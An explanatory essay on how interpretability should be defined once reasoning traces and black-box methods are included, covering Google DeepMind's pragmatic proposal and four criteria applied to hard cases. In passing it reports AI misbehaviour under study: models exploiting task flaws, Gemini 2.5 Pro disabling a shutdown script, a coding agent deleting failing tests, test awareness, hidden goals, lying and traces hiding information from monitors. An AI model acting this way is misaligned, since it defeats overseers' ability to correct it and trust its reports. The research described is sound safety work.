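# Where interpretability ends once reasoning traces and black-box methods count

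## What can be read from a language model: internals, reasoning traces and behaviour

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a trained model behaves as it does. The field exists because nobody writes a large language model's abilities by hand. Developers choose a design, a body of text and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei quotes Chris Olah, with whom he co-founded the AI company Anthropic, as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Inside, a model consists of large matrices of unlabelled numbers.

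Until recently, explaining a language model mostly meant working from the numbers inside it. Newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes at great length, and a person can read it. Researchers disagree about whether reading it counts as interpretability. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing roughly what a model computes, what it writes, and how much of each an investigator can see.

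### From a question to an answer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and layers called multi-layer perceptrons work on each position separately. The model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does. They are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and these change with every input. Weights and activations make up the model's internals.

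The top of the stack outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the stack again on the longer text. Because the stack has a fixed height, the model can take only so many computational steps in a row before it has to produce a token. But if it writes down an intermediate result, that result enters the next run at the bottom of the stack, and the model can build on it.

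A reasoning model is a language model whose developers have trained it to write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before its answer. The same layers produce both, token by token. Traces can be long. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Extended thinking* recommends starting with about 1,000 tokens of reasoning for simple tasks and 16,000 or more for complex ones.

### Asking a model how it added two numbers

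In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. How well an investigator can check that explanation depends on what she has access to.

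Suppose she has only the outputs, as any customer does. The arithmetic in the explanation is sound, but the model wrote it after the answer, so it played no part in producing the answer. She can look for more by prompting, or choosing the wording of the input. For example, she might ask in ten different ways and see whether the explanation stays the same. She can also try prefilling, or writing the first words of the model's reply ("I began with a rough guess of") and letting the model continue. Not every model allows this. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software firm Agno, lists Claude 4.6 and later models as not supporting it.

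She can also run a behavioural evaluation, which measures what a model does, and how often, over a set of test situations. She could give the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and study its mistakes. Suppose it sometimes answers 85 for 36+59. A forgotten carry would produce that error, but so would a method that gets the last digit right and slightly underestimates the sum. She would learn how reliable the model's addition is, but not which method it uses.

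Suppose she also had a reasoning trace, although Haiku wrote none here because it had to answer in one word. The trace might work through the sum column by column, or it might note that the user had already given away the answer. Either way, the model would have written it before the answer and had it as input when producing the answer, which would make it better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. It is hard to say how much better, because the model can do a sum this easy in a single pass through its layers and could write out the columns without needing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, says in an issue brief that traces in general may not perfectly reflect the internal computation, but that in current frontier models they often correlate with it.

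Investigators outside a company often cannot read the raw reasoning traces of its models. Anthropic tells programmers in its documentation that they see a summary of Claude's reasoning, never the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI also showed summaries instead of raw traces for its first reasoning models. If a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run it and read its full traces.

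All of these are black-box methods, which need only the model's input and output text, including the trace. White-box methods read or alter the model's internals, and Lindsey and colleagues used internals to get an answer about the sum.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many candidate concepts, called features, of which only a few are active at any moment. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of this tool to trace which features influenced which others as a model added two numbers. One path estimated the rough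 size of the sum and ended in a feature for "the sum is near 92", while a parallel path used a lookup for the last digits, in which a 6 and a 9 make a number ending in 5, and the two results combined to give 95.

The model did not use the column method it had described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this is because it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

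The researchers also checked that the last-digit feature affects the model's output. The feature was active even in text without an explicit sum, for instance where the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960. When they swapped it for the feature that handles two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Probes and steering are two other common white-box tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether the sum will end in 5. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) caution in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, so the model may not be using the information a probe finds. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. Anthropic once amplified the feature for the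 Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

The internals showed how the model added 36 and 59 better than anything it wrote did, but that prompt was very short. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only a small fraction of the mechanism. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, says the work takes a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words. A reasoning trace can contain thousands of words.

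### How readable text became a matter for safety

Interpretability is older than language models. Sharkey and colleagues describe how early researchers built small models that people could follow, such as decision trees. As networks grew, researchers began asking why a model had made a particular decision, and looked for the parts of the input that had mattered. Some of their best-known methods, such as LIME, work by changing the input and observing the output, so interpretability in the broad sense has never required access to a model's internals. Mechanistic interpretability came later. Its researchers study a network's internals to learn how it solves a whole class of problems.

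Mechanistic interpretability was modelled on reverse engineering. Researchers break a network into parts, propose what each part does, and then test the proposal. Olah pursued this first at Google and then at OpenAI, while the field worked on image models. Researchers found, for example, neurons that detect wheels feeding into a neuron that detects cars. Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic turned to language models in 2021.

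One argument for studying a model's internals is that its method may look nothing like a person's. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, which researchers worked out only in retrospect. Amodei argues on safety grounds that a model's outward behaviour is poor evidence of whether it deceives people, and he compares relying on it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist.

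Readable reasoning came from work on improving models' performance. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples, with the steps written out, before each question. One question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after seeing examples that gave only the answers, but after seeing worked examples it wrote out the subtraction and addition and answered 9. With eight worked examples, Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, set a record on a benchmark of mathematical word problems.

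Wei and colleagues found that writing out the steps before the answer improved accuracy. When models wrote a row of dots instead, or wrote the steps after the answer, they were about as accurate as with no steps. Wei and colleagues also listed as an advantage of the method that a chain of thought offers "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", though they added that nobody yet knew how to fully characterise the computations behind an answer.

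OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to reason at length before answering. On that year's AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each, compared with 12% for its predecessor GPT-4o. OpenAI also argued that developers could monitor the reasoning trace to "read the mind" of the model, provided the trace was faithful and legible and they did not train the model to write acceptable thoughts. This was one reason OpenAI hid raw traces from users, along with competitive advantage.

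By July 2025 the idea had support across the industry. That month, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called readable traces a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Its 41 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and about a dozen other organisations. They proposed monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's traces and flags signs that the model intends to misbehave. This had already worked in some cases, because models that exploited flaws in their tasks had often written something like "Let's hack" beforehand.

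Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect reasoning traces to be informative. The first is that on a hard enough task, a transformer has to write down its intermediate results, because text is the only way for information to get from the late layers back to the early ones. The second, which they consider less robust, is that it often writes them down on easier tasks too. Neither reason guarantees an informative trace, since even on a hard task the model needs to write down only some of its reasoning, and the incriminating part may be missing.

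The opportunity to monitor reasoning traces is fragile because it depends on how developers currently train models. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does little to keep a model's traces in plain English. If developers reward traces for looking good, the traces may reflect less of how the model reached its decision. Some newer designs let a model reason at length in its activations without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to measure how well their models' traces can be monitored and to publish the results. They recommend monitoring only as an addition to existing safety research.

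The statement doesn't require anyone to call this work interpretability, but one of its observations makes the old boundary awkward. Korbak and colleagues point out that during reinforcement learning, developers treat the trace much as they treat activations. Nobody grades it directly, and training shapes it only through its contribution to the final answer. One can therefore see the trace as an intermediate quantity in the computation, written in English. One can also see it as more output, with no more reason to trust it as an explanation of the model than Haiku's account of carrying the 1.

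Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved towards using whatever method suits the task. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, including the team's leader, Neel Nanda, count "just read the chain of thought" among the best safety techniques available. This raises the question of whether reading a chain of thought counts as interpretability if it helps to explain a model.

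## The proposal to count any work that seeks understanding or uses internals

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, one of the best known in the field, proposed a definition of interpretability broad enough to include reading reasoning traces. The definition is in an appendix to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long blog post that explains why the team has stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team now chooses problems by how much they matter to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and uses whatever method solves them. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Most of the post is advice on choosing projects and noticing when they have failed.

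### Two definitions and four kinds of work

Google DeepMind's team grants that the field has no agreed definition of mechanistic interpretability, and defines each word separately. It uses "mechanistic" for work on a model's internals and "interpretability" for work that tries to understand or explain a model's behaviour, whether a single odd action or a tendency across a range of situations. Mechanistic interpretability is the overlap, where researchers use internals to understand or explain behaviour.

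Work can have either property without the other, so the definitions produce a table with four cells.

| | Aims to understand or explain the model | Has some other aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Mechanistic interpretability, e.g. finding features that are active when a model recognises a name | "Model internals", e.g. a probe that flags attempts at misuse |
| Uses only inputs and outputs | Black-box interpretability, e.g. reading a trace to find out why a model disabled a shutdown script | Standard machine learning, e.g. fine-tuning a model on better data |

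The example in the first cell comes from a project the team supervised, in which Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando studied why models hallucinate. They found features that seemed to be active only when the model could recall facts about the person or thing in the text. Steering with these features could make a model invent an answer where it would otherwise have written "I don't know", or write "I don't know" in reply to an easy question. The misuse probe also reads activations, but it is used to catch bad requests, which it can do without anyone learning how the model works. The team admits that "model internals" is a sloppy name for this kind of work and asks for suggestions.

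"Mechanistic" is deliberately broad here. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, only for the search for explanations of the mechanisms by which a model works. Google DeepMind's team objects that much of the community's work would not meet that definition. In the team's view, sparse autoencoders, for instance, reproduce activations with too much error to count as reverse-engineering, and they show what a model represents rather than how it computes.

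Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They require mechanistic work to engage with internals and also to establish cause and effect by intervening on them. A probe alone doesn't qualify, because it shows only that a property can be decoded from the activations. It can qualify once researchers use the direction it found to change what the model does. Barez and colleagues describe the pragmatic school as indifferent to method, but they mostly limit their own survey to work on internals. Neither they nor the Google DeepMind team would call reading a trace mechanistic interpretability.

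### From "and" to "or"

When Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he described mechanistic interpretability as finding out what models do, and why and how, by looking at their internals rather than their outputs. Google DeepMind's team describes its past work in roughly those terms, as "mechanistic AND interpretability", which meant using internals solely to gain understanding. It now gives its scope as "mechanistic OR interpretability", which includes any work that seeks understanding or uses internals, and so covers three cells of the table instead of one.

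The proposal's main justification is the track record of these methods. Researchers at Anthropic had used steering to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 act less as though it were in a test, which helped rescue a safety evaluation without explaining much about the model. Black-box methods had also done better than the team expected. The team found reading reasoning traces convenient and powerful, and prefilling was the best available way to get models to reveal secret knowledge.

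The team also no longer thinks that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous. Experiments on internals can mislead too. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled part did. Steering a model by subtracting a direction for test awareness might also disturb concepts related to misbehaviour, and so cause the misbehaviour it seems to uncover. The team thinks rigour depends on whether researchers try to falsify their hypotheses and gather evidence from several sources. It argues that designing an experiment that copies activations from one run of a model into another takes much the same care about confounders as choosing the best small edit to a prompt.

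This is a generalisation from the team's own projects, and the post does not systematically compare the two kinds of method. The generalisation is also compatible with there being questions that only one kind can answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its written explanation misdescribed the method it had used, and Lindsey and colleagues had to examine the model's internals to find that out.

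Reasoning models gave researchers a more practical reason to look beyond internals. In a companion post on research areas, Google DeepMind's team imagines a model working on a maths problem. It spends 50 sentences on an approach that fails, writes "Wait", checks its work, and switches to another. After 40 more sentences it reaches the right answer, which it then checks and repeats. If a researcher who wants to know how the model got there studies the computation behind the final answer, she will probably find that the model copied it from the trace. If she goes back to where the answer first appears, she may find it came from the last two sentences of working. But the hard part might have been choosing the second approach, or writing "Wait".

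Most white-box tools study how a model computes a single token, with the preceding text held fixed. The team estimates that a model with about 50 layers can carry out about 100 sequential steps while computing one token, and about 100,000 while writing a 1,000-token trace. It thinks the problem is tractable, but says it doesn't currently know how to reverse-engineer a case like this one. Much of the behaviour that worries safety researchers now occurs in long traces, where the older methods are hardest to apply.

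Google DeepMind's team does not call for an end to reverse-engineering. It calls it "one bet among several" and says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with time and investment. But it thinks the next researcher choosing what to work on would usually do more good on safety problems in current models. This is partly because the team, though uncertain when AGI will arrive, puts enough weight on two to five years to favour work that produces results soon. Its members disagree about how much undirected basic science the field should do. They want to judge reverse-engineering, like everything else, by what it achieves on tasks, and they say they would be delighted if it produced a complicated method that verifiably worked.

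### How the team picks problems and checks its answers

Once a team accepts any method, it needs some other way to tell whether its research is making progress. Google DeepMind's team starts from a long-term goal, which it calls a North Star, and pairs it with a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for the goal. For example, developers can't check whether future models behave as intended if the models act differently when tested. The North Star in this case is to prevent that, and the proxy task is to suppress the behaviour in a current model that already shows it.

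On this view, a proxy task is good if success at it should make a researcher believe she is closer to the North Star. A benchmark of models that write "I should lie now" would fail this test, because a lie detector that catches only those cases would score well and still miss strategic deception. The team also acknowledges weaknesses in proxies it likes. It praises an auditing game in which some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it, but the investigators had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the winning solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises a more general concern, that success on a proxy means little unless it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy and fail the real goal.

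A proxy task can measure understanding itself. A researcher who thinks she knows why a model does something can predict what an intervention will do and then try it. The team wants the prediction to be about behaviour, because it is too easy to validate one interpretability concept with another. It prefers a finding that a steering vector made from prompts about evaluation increases blackmail to a finding that a feature "is causally meaningful" and seems to represent evaluation awareness.

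Researchers can also begin from curiosity and find the proxy task later, provided they set a time limit. Google DeepMind's team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. If researchers still have no promising proxy task by the deadline, the team advises extending it at most once. In one project the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason, so they compared a reasoning model's next-token predictions with those of its base model. The predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks from a line of thought. When the researchers had the base model continue from "Wait", it was decent at backtracking too. They suspected that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at timing it.

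To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model occasionally used a steering vector to push it to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The project used output probabilities, forced continuations and steering, so it doesn't fit neatly in either row of the table, and the researchers didn't need to decide where it belonged.

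The remaining rule is to try the simplest method first. The team starts with prompting, steering, probing, prefilling and reading the trace, and builds something new only when those fail. When it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, it read the traces, tested its hypothesis by changing the prompt, and stopped there. It had learned the risk of starting with a more complicated method in 2024, when it spent months improving how well sparse autoencoders reproduced activations without knowing how useful the improvement was. Complicated methods also have more settings to tune and more places for bugs, which matters most on large models, where every experiment is slow.

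Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering on Sonnet 4.5, told Google DeepMind's team that he finds objective tasks useful for validating a result at the end but not much help along the way. A project he supervised on the persona of an AI assistant began with a month or two of trying things without a clear goal, and might have gone nowhere if it had started with one. The Google DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good taste and early access to new models, where there is more to discover by chance, and that most readers have neither. They may well be right, but then the two-week limit is advice for researchers without those advantages rather than a general finding about how discoveries happen.

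### What holds the three cells together

In a section of the post headed "Is This Really Mech Interp?", Google DeepMind's team answers no. It says that it is proposing something broader, that this is the wrong question, and that it doesn't particularly care what people call the team. The name has varied. As early as February 2023, the podcast AXRP (2023) introduced Nanda as about to join DeepMind's "language model interpretability team", without the word "mechanistic".

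Still, the scope excludes very little. A project falls outside it only if it neither uses internals nor seeks understanding, and both conditions can be read broadly. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so on a literal reading it uses internals, but the team treats ordinary end-to-end training as standard machine learning. "Working with internals" must therefore mean something like picking out a particular direction or component, rather than specifying the output and letting training determine what changes. The understanding condition is even looser. If interpretability includes how a model is likely to behave over a range of situations, an ordinary benchmark arguably qualifies.

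The proposal includes very mixed work. The team used language models to search transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning for strange behaviour, and found some signs of test awareness along with outbursts such as "My trust in reality is fading". That project uses text to find out what a model is like, while a misuse probe uses activations to catch bad requests. They differ in both method and aim, and the proposal puts them in the same field only because each has something in common with mechanistic interpretability as it used to be. An engineer who catches the same requests with a separate text classifier is outside the field, even though she does the same job as an engineer who uses a probe.

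The team bases this on comparative advantage, the economist's idea that people should do what they are relatively good at, given what everyone else can do. It doesn't claim a single concept, and one is hard to see here. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda (2025) describes how the team selects problems through a series of filters. The team starts with everything that might help AGI go well and keeps what is on the critical path. It then asks which of those problems suit interpretability researchers, which Nanda calls "a much broader question than just 'is this interpretability research?'", and which of them it can study on current models. He says these researchers' advantages include working with internals, even for purposes other than interpretability, and investigating a model's behaviour in depth, even without using internals.

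This explains why the same people might reasonably do both jobs. Someone who has spent years testing hypotheses about activations can apply the same habits to traces, and can build a probe when one is needed. But comparative advantage depends on what other people can do. Google DeepMind's team concedes that a scientific mindset is "hardly unique to interpretability" and, in a companion post, that interpretability has only a limited advantage in AI control, which is research on getting useful work out of possibly misaligned models without letting them cause serious harm. If every machine learning engineer became good at reading traces, interpretability researchers would lose their advantage at it, but a trace would explain as much as it had before. A boundary drawn this way helps in deciding who should work on a problem, but not in identifying what kind of evidence the work produces.

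The proposal is a rough guide to choosing projects, not a firm limit on methods. The team says researchers should choose problems where they expect internals or the pursuit of understanding to help, and then try everything that might work. Sometimes better training data will be enough. That is standard machine learning, which the proposal excludes, so a project can start inside its scope and end outside it.

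The team's definition of interpretability doesn't mention internals, so reading a trace to explain what a model did already counts as interpretability, though not the mechanistic kind. The "or" in the proposal is needed only to include steering and probes that explain nothing. Someone could therefore accept trace reading as part of the field and reject that kind of steering and probing, or the reverse.

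## Four criteria for what counts as interpretability, tested on hard cases

Google DeepMind's team sorts research by whether it uses model internals and whether its goal is understanding. Someone deciding what counts as interpretability might add two more criteria, which are what the researcher claims and whether that claim could be shown to be wrong.

The access criterion requires the method to read or alter the model's weights or activations. The aim criterion requires the researcher to seek an explanation of what the model does, not only a better result. The object criterion requires the researcher's claim to be about the process inside the model that leads to an output, not only about which outputs go with which inputs. The test criterion requires the claim to imply a falsifiable prediction about the effect of changing something, such as the prompt, the trace or an activation.

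A false claim can meet these criteria. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. This claim meets the object criterion because it describes a process inside the model, and the test criterion because it implies that disabling whatever did the carrying would make the answer wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had used another method. The criteria should admit such claims because a field needs room for hypotheses that turn out wrong.

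### What earlier definitions require

Researchers were arguing about the word "interpretability" well before models wrote reasoning traces. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded that the word covered several distinct ideas and divided them into transparency (how the model works) and post-hoc explanation (what else people can learn from the model). Transparency comes in three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that training will settle on a single solution.

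Post-hoc explanations include written justifications, pictures of which parts of the input mattered, and comparisons with similar cases. A diagnosis model might help a doctor by pointing to similar patients, without revealing how it reached its diagnosis. Lipton thinks this can still count as interpretation, so his broad sense of the term requires only the aim criterion, while transparency also requires the object criterion. He warns that post-hoc explanations can mislead, as when admissions officers credit an applicant's "leadership" but the real reason is discrimination. He therefore wants authors to state which sense they mean and to show that a post-hoc explanation achieves a stated objective. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined and still uses his three kinds of transparency.

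Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability". The broad technical use covers any research that describes a model's internals, which comes close to the access criterion alone. The narrow technical use covers only research that discovers causal mechanisms in the network's intermediate representations that explain at least part of how it gets from input to output. Their example is how a language model continues the sequence ABABA with a B. Some attention heads search for an earlier A, and others attend to the token that followed it. This narrow sense combines access, object and test. It excludes experiments on inputs and outputs alone, as well as studies that only correlate activations with inputs. Some researchers want a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most early work in the field, including the ABABA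 example.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's remaining uses of "mechanistic" are cultural. The word can mean any research from the community that calls itself mechanistic, or any interpretability research, especially on language models. The narrower use depends on who wrote a paper, whatever methods they used, so none of the four criteria can capture it. Google DeepMind's appeal to comparative advantage is closer to this use than to either technical sense, because it starts from what a particular group is good at.

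*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the strictest of these academic definitions. It requires a mechanistic explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation is about the neural network itself, not the larger system that picks tokens, calls tools or runs the network repeatedly. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the model. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. A falsifiable explanation yields "testable predictions", as their companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) puts it. The first two conditions are together a strict version of the object criterion, and the last two are a strict version of the test criterion. Access isn't one of the conditions, but it is hard to see how anyone could check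 such an explanation without it.

On this definition, someone who reads a reasoning trace isn't doing mechanistic interpretability, because she is explaining the system rather than the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think trace reading may well be useful. They object only to the label, and want people to "refrain from calling daffodils tulips". They also concede that the field focuses on the model rather than the system for historical reasons.

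### Two models that no conversation can tell apart

Two models could give the same replies and write the same reasoning traces for every possible input. When a user asks for a sum, both write out the column method, but one adds by columns internally while the other combines a rough estimate with a lookup of the last digit, as Haiku did. An investigator who has only their text would say that both add by columns.

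She is trying to explain the models, and her claim is about the process inside them, so she meets the aim and object criteria. But she is wrong about one of the models, and she cannot find out which by prompting them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the model's own. The column explanation is behaviourally faithful to both models but explanatorily faithful to only one. To measure explanatory faithfulness, Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the explanation as an algorithm and check how closely the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the model's activations over a chosen set of inputs.

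The test criterion gives an awkward result here. The investigator's claim implies a prediction that could fail, about what would happen if the part of the network that performs the carry were disabled, but only someone with access to the network's internals could test it. Anyone who counts black-box work as interpretability because it makes claims about the model's reasoning has to accept that some of those claims can't be tested with black-box evidence.

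If the two models never behave differently, the difference between them seems not to matter, as long as nobody retrains or alters them. But nobody can check every input, and two models that agree on everything investigators have tried may disagree on the next prompt. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. That was correct in the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it would have given patients with asthma less care. A second model could have matched its predictions on most past patients without relying on asthma, and a doctor would have had good reason to want to know which one she was using.

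### A lie detector that nobody can explain

A team trains a classifier on a model's activations, and it detects the model's lies almost perfectly, but nobody knows what it is picking up. This work meets only the access criterion. The team's goal was to build a detector, and the detector labels replies without describing how a lie comes about. Its labels can be wrong, but they only predict which replies are lies, not what would happen if someone changed the prompt or an activation.

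Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. The detector achieves a practical goal, but it doesn't meet this definition because the team achieved that goal without any knowledge of mechanisms.

How much would the team have to add? Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three conditions from earlier work by Harding for saying that activations represent a property:

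- They carry information about the property, so that someone can train a successful probe.
- The model uses that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task.
- Someone can make the model misrepresent the property, for example by copying in activations from another input so that it mistakes the one in front of it.

The lie detector meets the information condition, but its accuracy doesn't establish whether it meets the others. It could depend on something that happened to accompany lies in the test data, much as the image models that Sharkey and colleagues mention identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount a more serious problem with many early probes, which appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones because the experiments were poorly designed.

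If the team removed the direction the classifier uses, and the model stopped lying while its other behaviour stayed the same, that would begin to explain the lying. But the work would still fail the aim criterion if the team only wanted fewer lies, while the same experiment would pass if another team ran it out of curiosity. Few people who care about explanation would want the verdict on a finding to depend on why the researchers ran the experiment.

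The access criterion has the opposite problem and includes too much. People who define the field by access to internals generally do so because they think the explanation lies there. They would hardly want to include an engineer who rounds off a model's weights so that it runs on a cheaper chip, yet she reads and alters nearly every weight.

### A system whose steps exchange English sentences

Some hard cases involve systems that nobody has built. One such system would work in thousands of small steps and pass only English sentences from each step to the next. A reader could see all of each step's inputs and outputs.

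Taken literally, the access criterion excludes her work, because the sentences she reads are neither weights nor activations. If the system passed the same content as lists of numbers, reading them would count. Someone who defends the criterion because they value seeing the process directly would presumably not want the answer to depend on the format. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's model-level condition also excludes her work, because she is explaining the system rather than the network, even if most of the interesting work happens in the sentences.

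She does meet the other criteria. She wants an explanation, her claims are about how the system gets to its answer, and she can test them by editing a sentence and predicting what later steps will do. People already talk about real reasoning traces this way. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes the purpose of interpretability as letting humans understand what a model is doing, and applies that to chains of thought. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), writes that if a chain of thought accurately reflected a model's internal reasoning, it would be "a sort of self-interpretability". He expects actual chains to be highly incomplete. The imaginary system's chain is less incomplete because only the chain passes between its steps, but what happens within a step remains hidden.

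Someone who can read each sentence may still not understand the system, because there might be a million sentences. Lipton denies that decision trees and rule lists are interpretable in themselves, since a person can't follow a large enough one in reasonable time. In his terms, the English system could be decomposable without being simulatable. The sentences might also not mean what they appear to mean, because a transformer can in principle hide information in its text in ways no monitor could detect.

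The case also shows that "interpretability" can refer to a property of a system or to a kind of research. Lipton's kinds of transparency are properties of a model or its training that a system could have before anyone studied it, while the access and aim criteria apply to research. The English system might therefore be very interpretable even if no one had done interpretability research on it.

### One changed line in a prompt

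A coding agent keeps deleting tests that its program fails. Its instructions include the line "Do not finish until every test passes." An investigator changes the line to "Report any tests that still fail", and the deletions stop in repeated runs. She concludes that the original line caused the deletions.

Her conclusion could have been wrong, and she was looking for an explanation, so she meets the test and aim criteria. She fails the access criterion, and she also fails the object criterion because her claim links an input to an output and leaves out everything in between. Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical sense explicitly excludes this kind of work. Yet she has explained why the agent misbehaved, which may be all that the engineer who has to fix it needs.

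Similar experiments on real models have found causes that reasoning traces left out. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Chen and colleagues, who added hints such as "the answer is C" to questions. Models usually chose the suggested answer, although they would often have chosen a different one without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such tests may overstate how unfaithful traces are, but comparing answers with and without the hint still shows that it mattered. Someone who relied on the traces to learn how the model reasoned would often have missed the hint's influence. Claims about a model's reasoning are more ambitious than claims about its inputs and outputs, but they can easily be less reliable.

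Changing the prompt can't settle how the hint had its effect. Barez and colleagues also describe a trigonometry problem to which Lindsey and colleagues had added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4. By examining its internals, the researchers found that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. Comparing prompts would have shown that the hint changed the answer, but not whether the model had worked backwards or had solved the problem properly and then replaced its answer with the hinted one. So the object criterion does track the difference between knowing what caused a behaviour and knowing how it did so.

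### The verdicts side by side

The table adds four ordinary kinds of research to the imaginary cases.

| Piece of work | Access | Aim | Object | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying from text alone how one of two look-alike models adds | No | Yes | Yes | Only with access |
| Catching lies with a classifier that nobody can explain | Yes | No | No | No |
| Explaining a system from the English its steps exchange | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
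| Changing one line of a prompt to find out why a model misbehaved | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reading a reasoning trace to explain an answer | No | Yes | Yes | If the reader predicts the effect of an edit |
| Training a probe to learn what a model represents | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Measuring how often a model misbehaves | No | No | No | No |
| Finding a circuit and intervening on it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

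Someone reading a trace often describes only what it contains. To meet the test criterion, she has to make a testable prediction, for example that the answer will change if someone removes a certain step. That prediction may well be wrong. In one case that Barez and colleagues describe, a model wrote "144 = 12 × 12" while working out the square root of 144, and it still answered 12 after researchers deleted that step.

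The probe is rated "partly" because the model may not use the information the probe finds. A behavioural evaluation that only measures a rate meets none of the four criteria. If the evaluator runs it with and without a suspected cause, it becomes the same kind of work as changing a line in a prompt.

Circuit analysis is the only entry that meets all four criteria, but its explanations can still be incomplete. Barez and colleagues point out in their survey of mechanistic interpretability that researchers may identify one causal pathway without being able to tell whether others contribute.

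The object and test criteria also admit cases their defenders would not want to include. Any claim about what happens inside a model meets the object criterion, even if a user got it by asking the model and believing the reply. A company that compares two prompts to see which sells more subscriptions meets the test criterion, because it is testing a causal claim that could fail, but it isn't doing interpretability. The test criterion would also exclude much of the field's own research. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that current mechanistic interpretability work rarely refers to causality, even though the field took its name from causal mechanisms.

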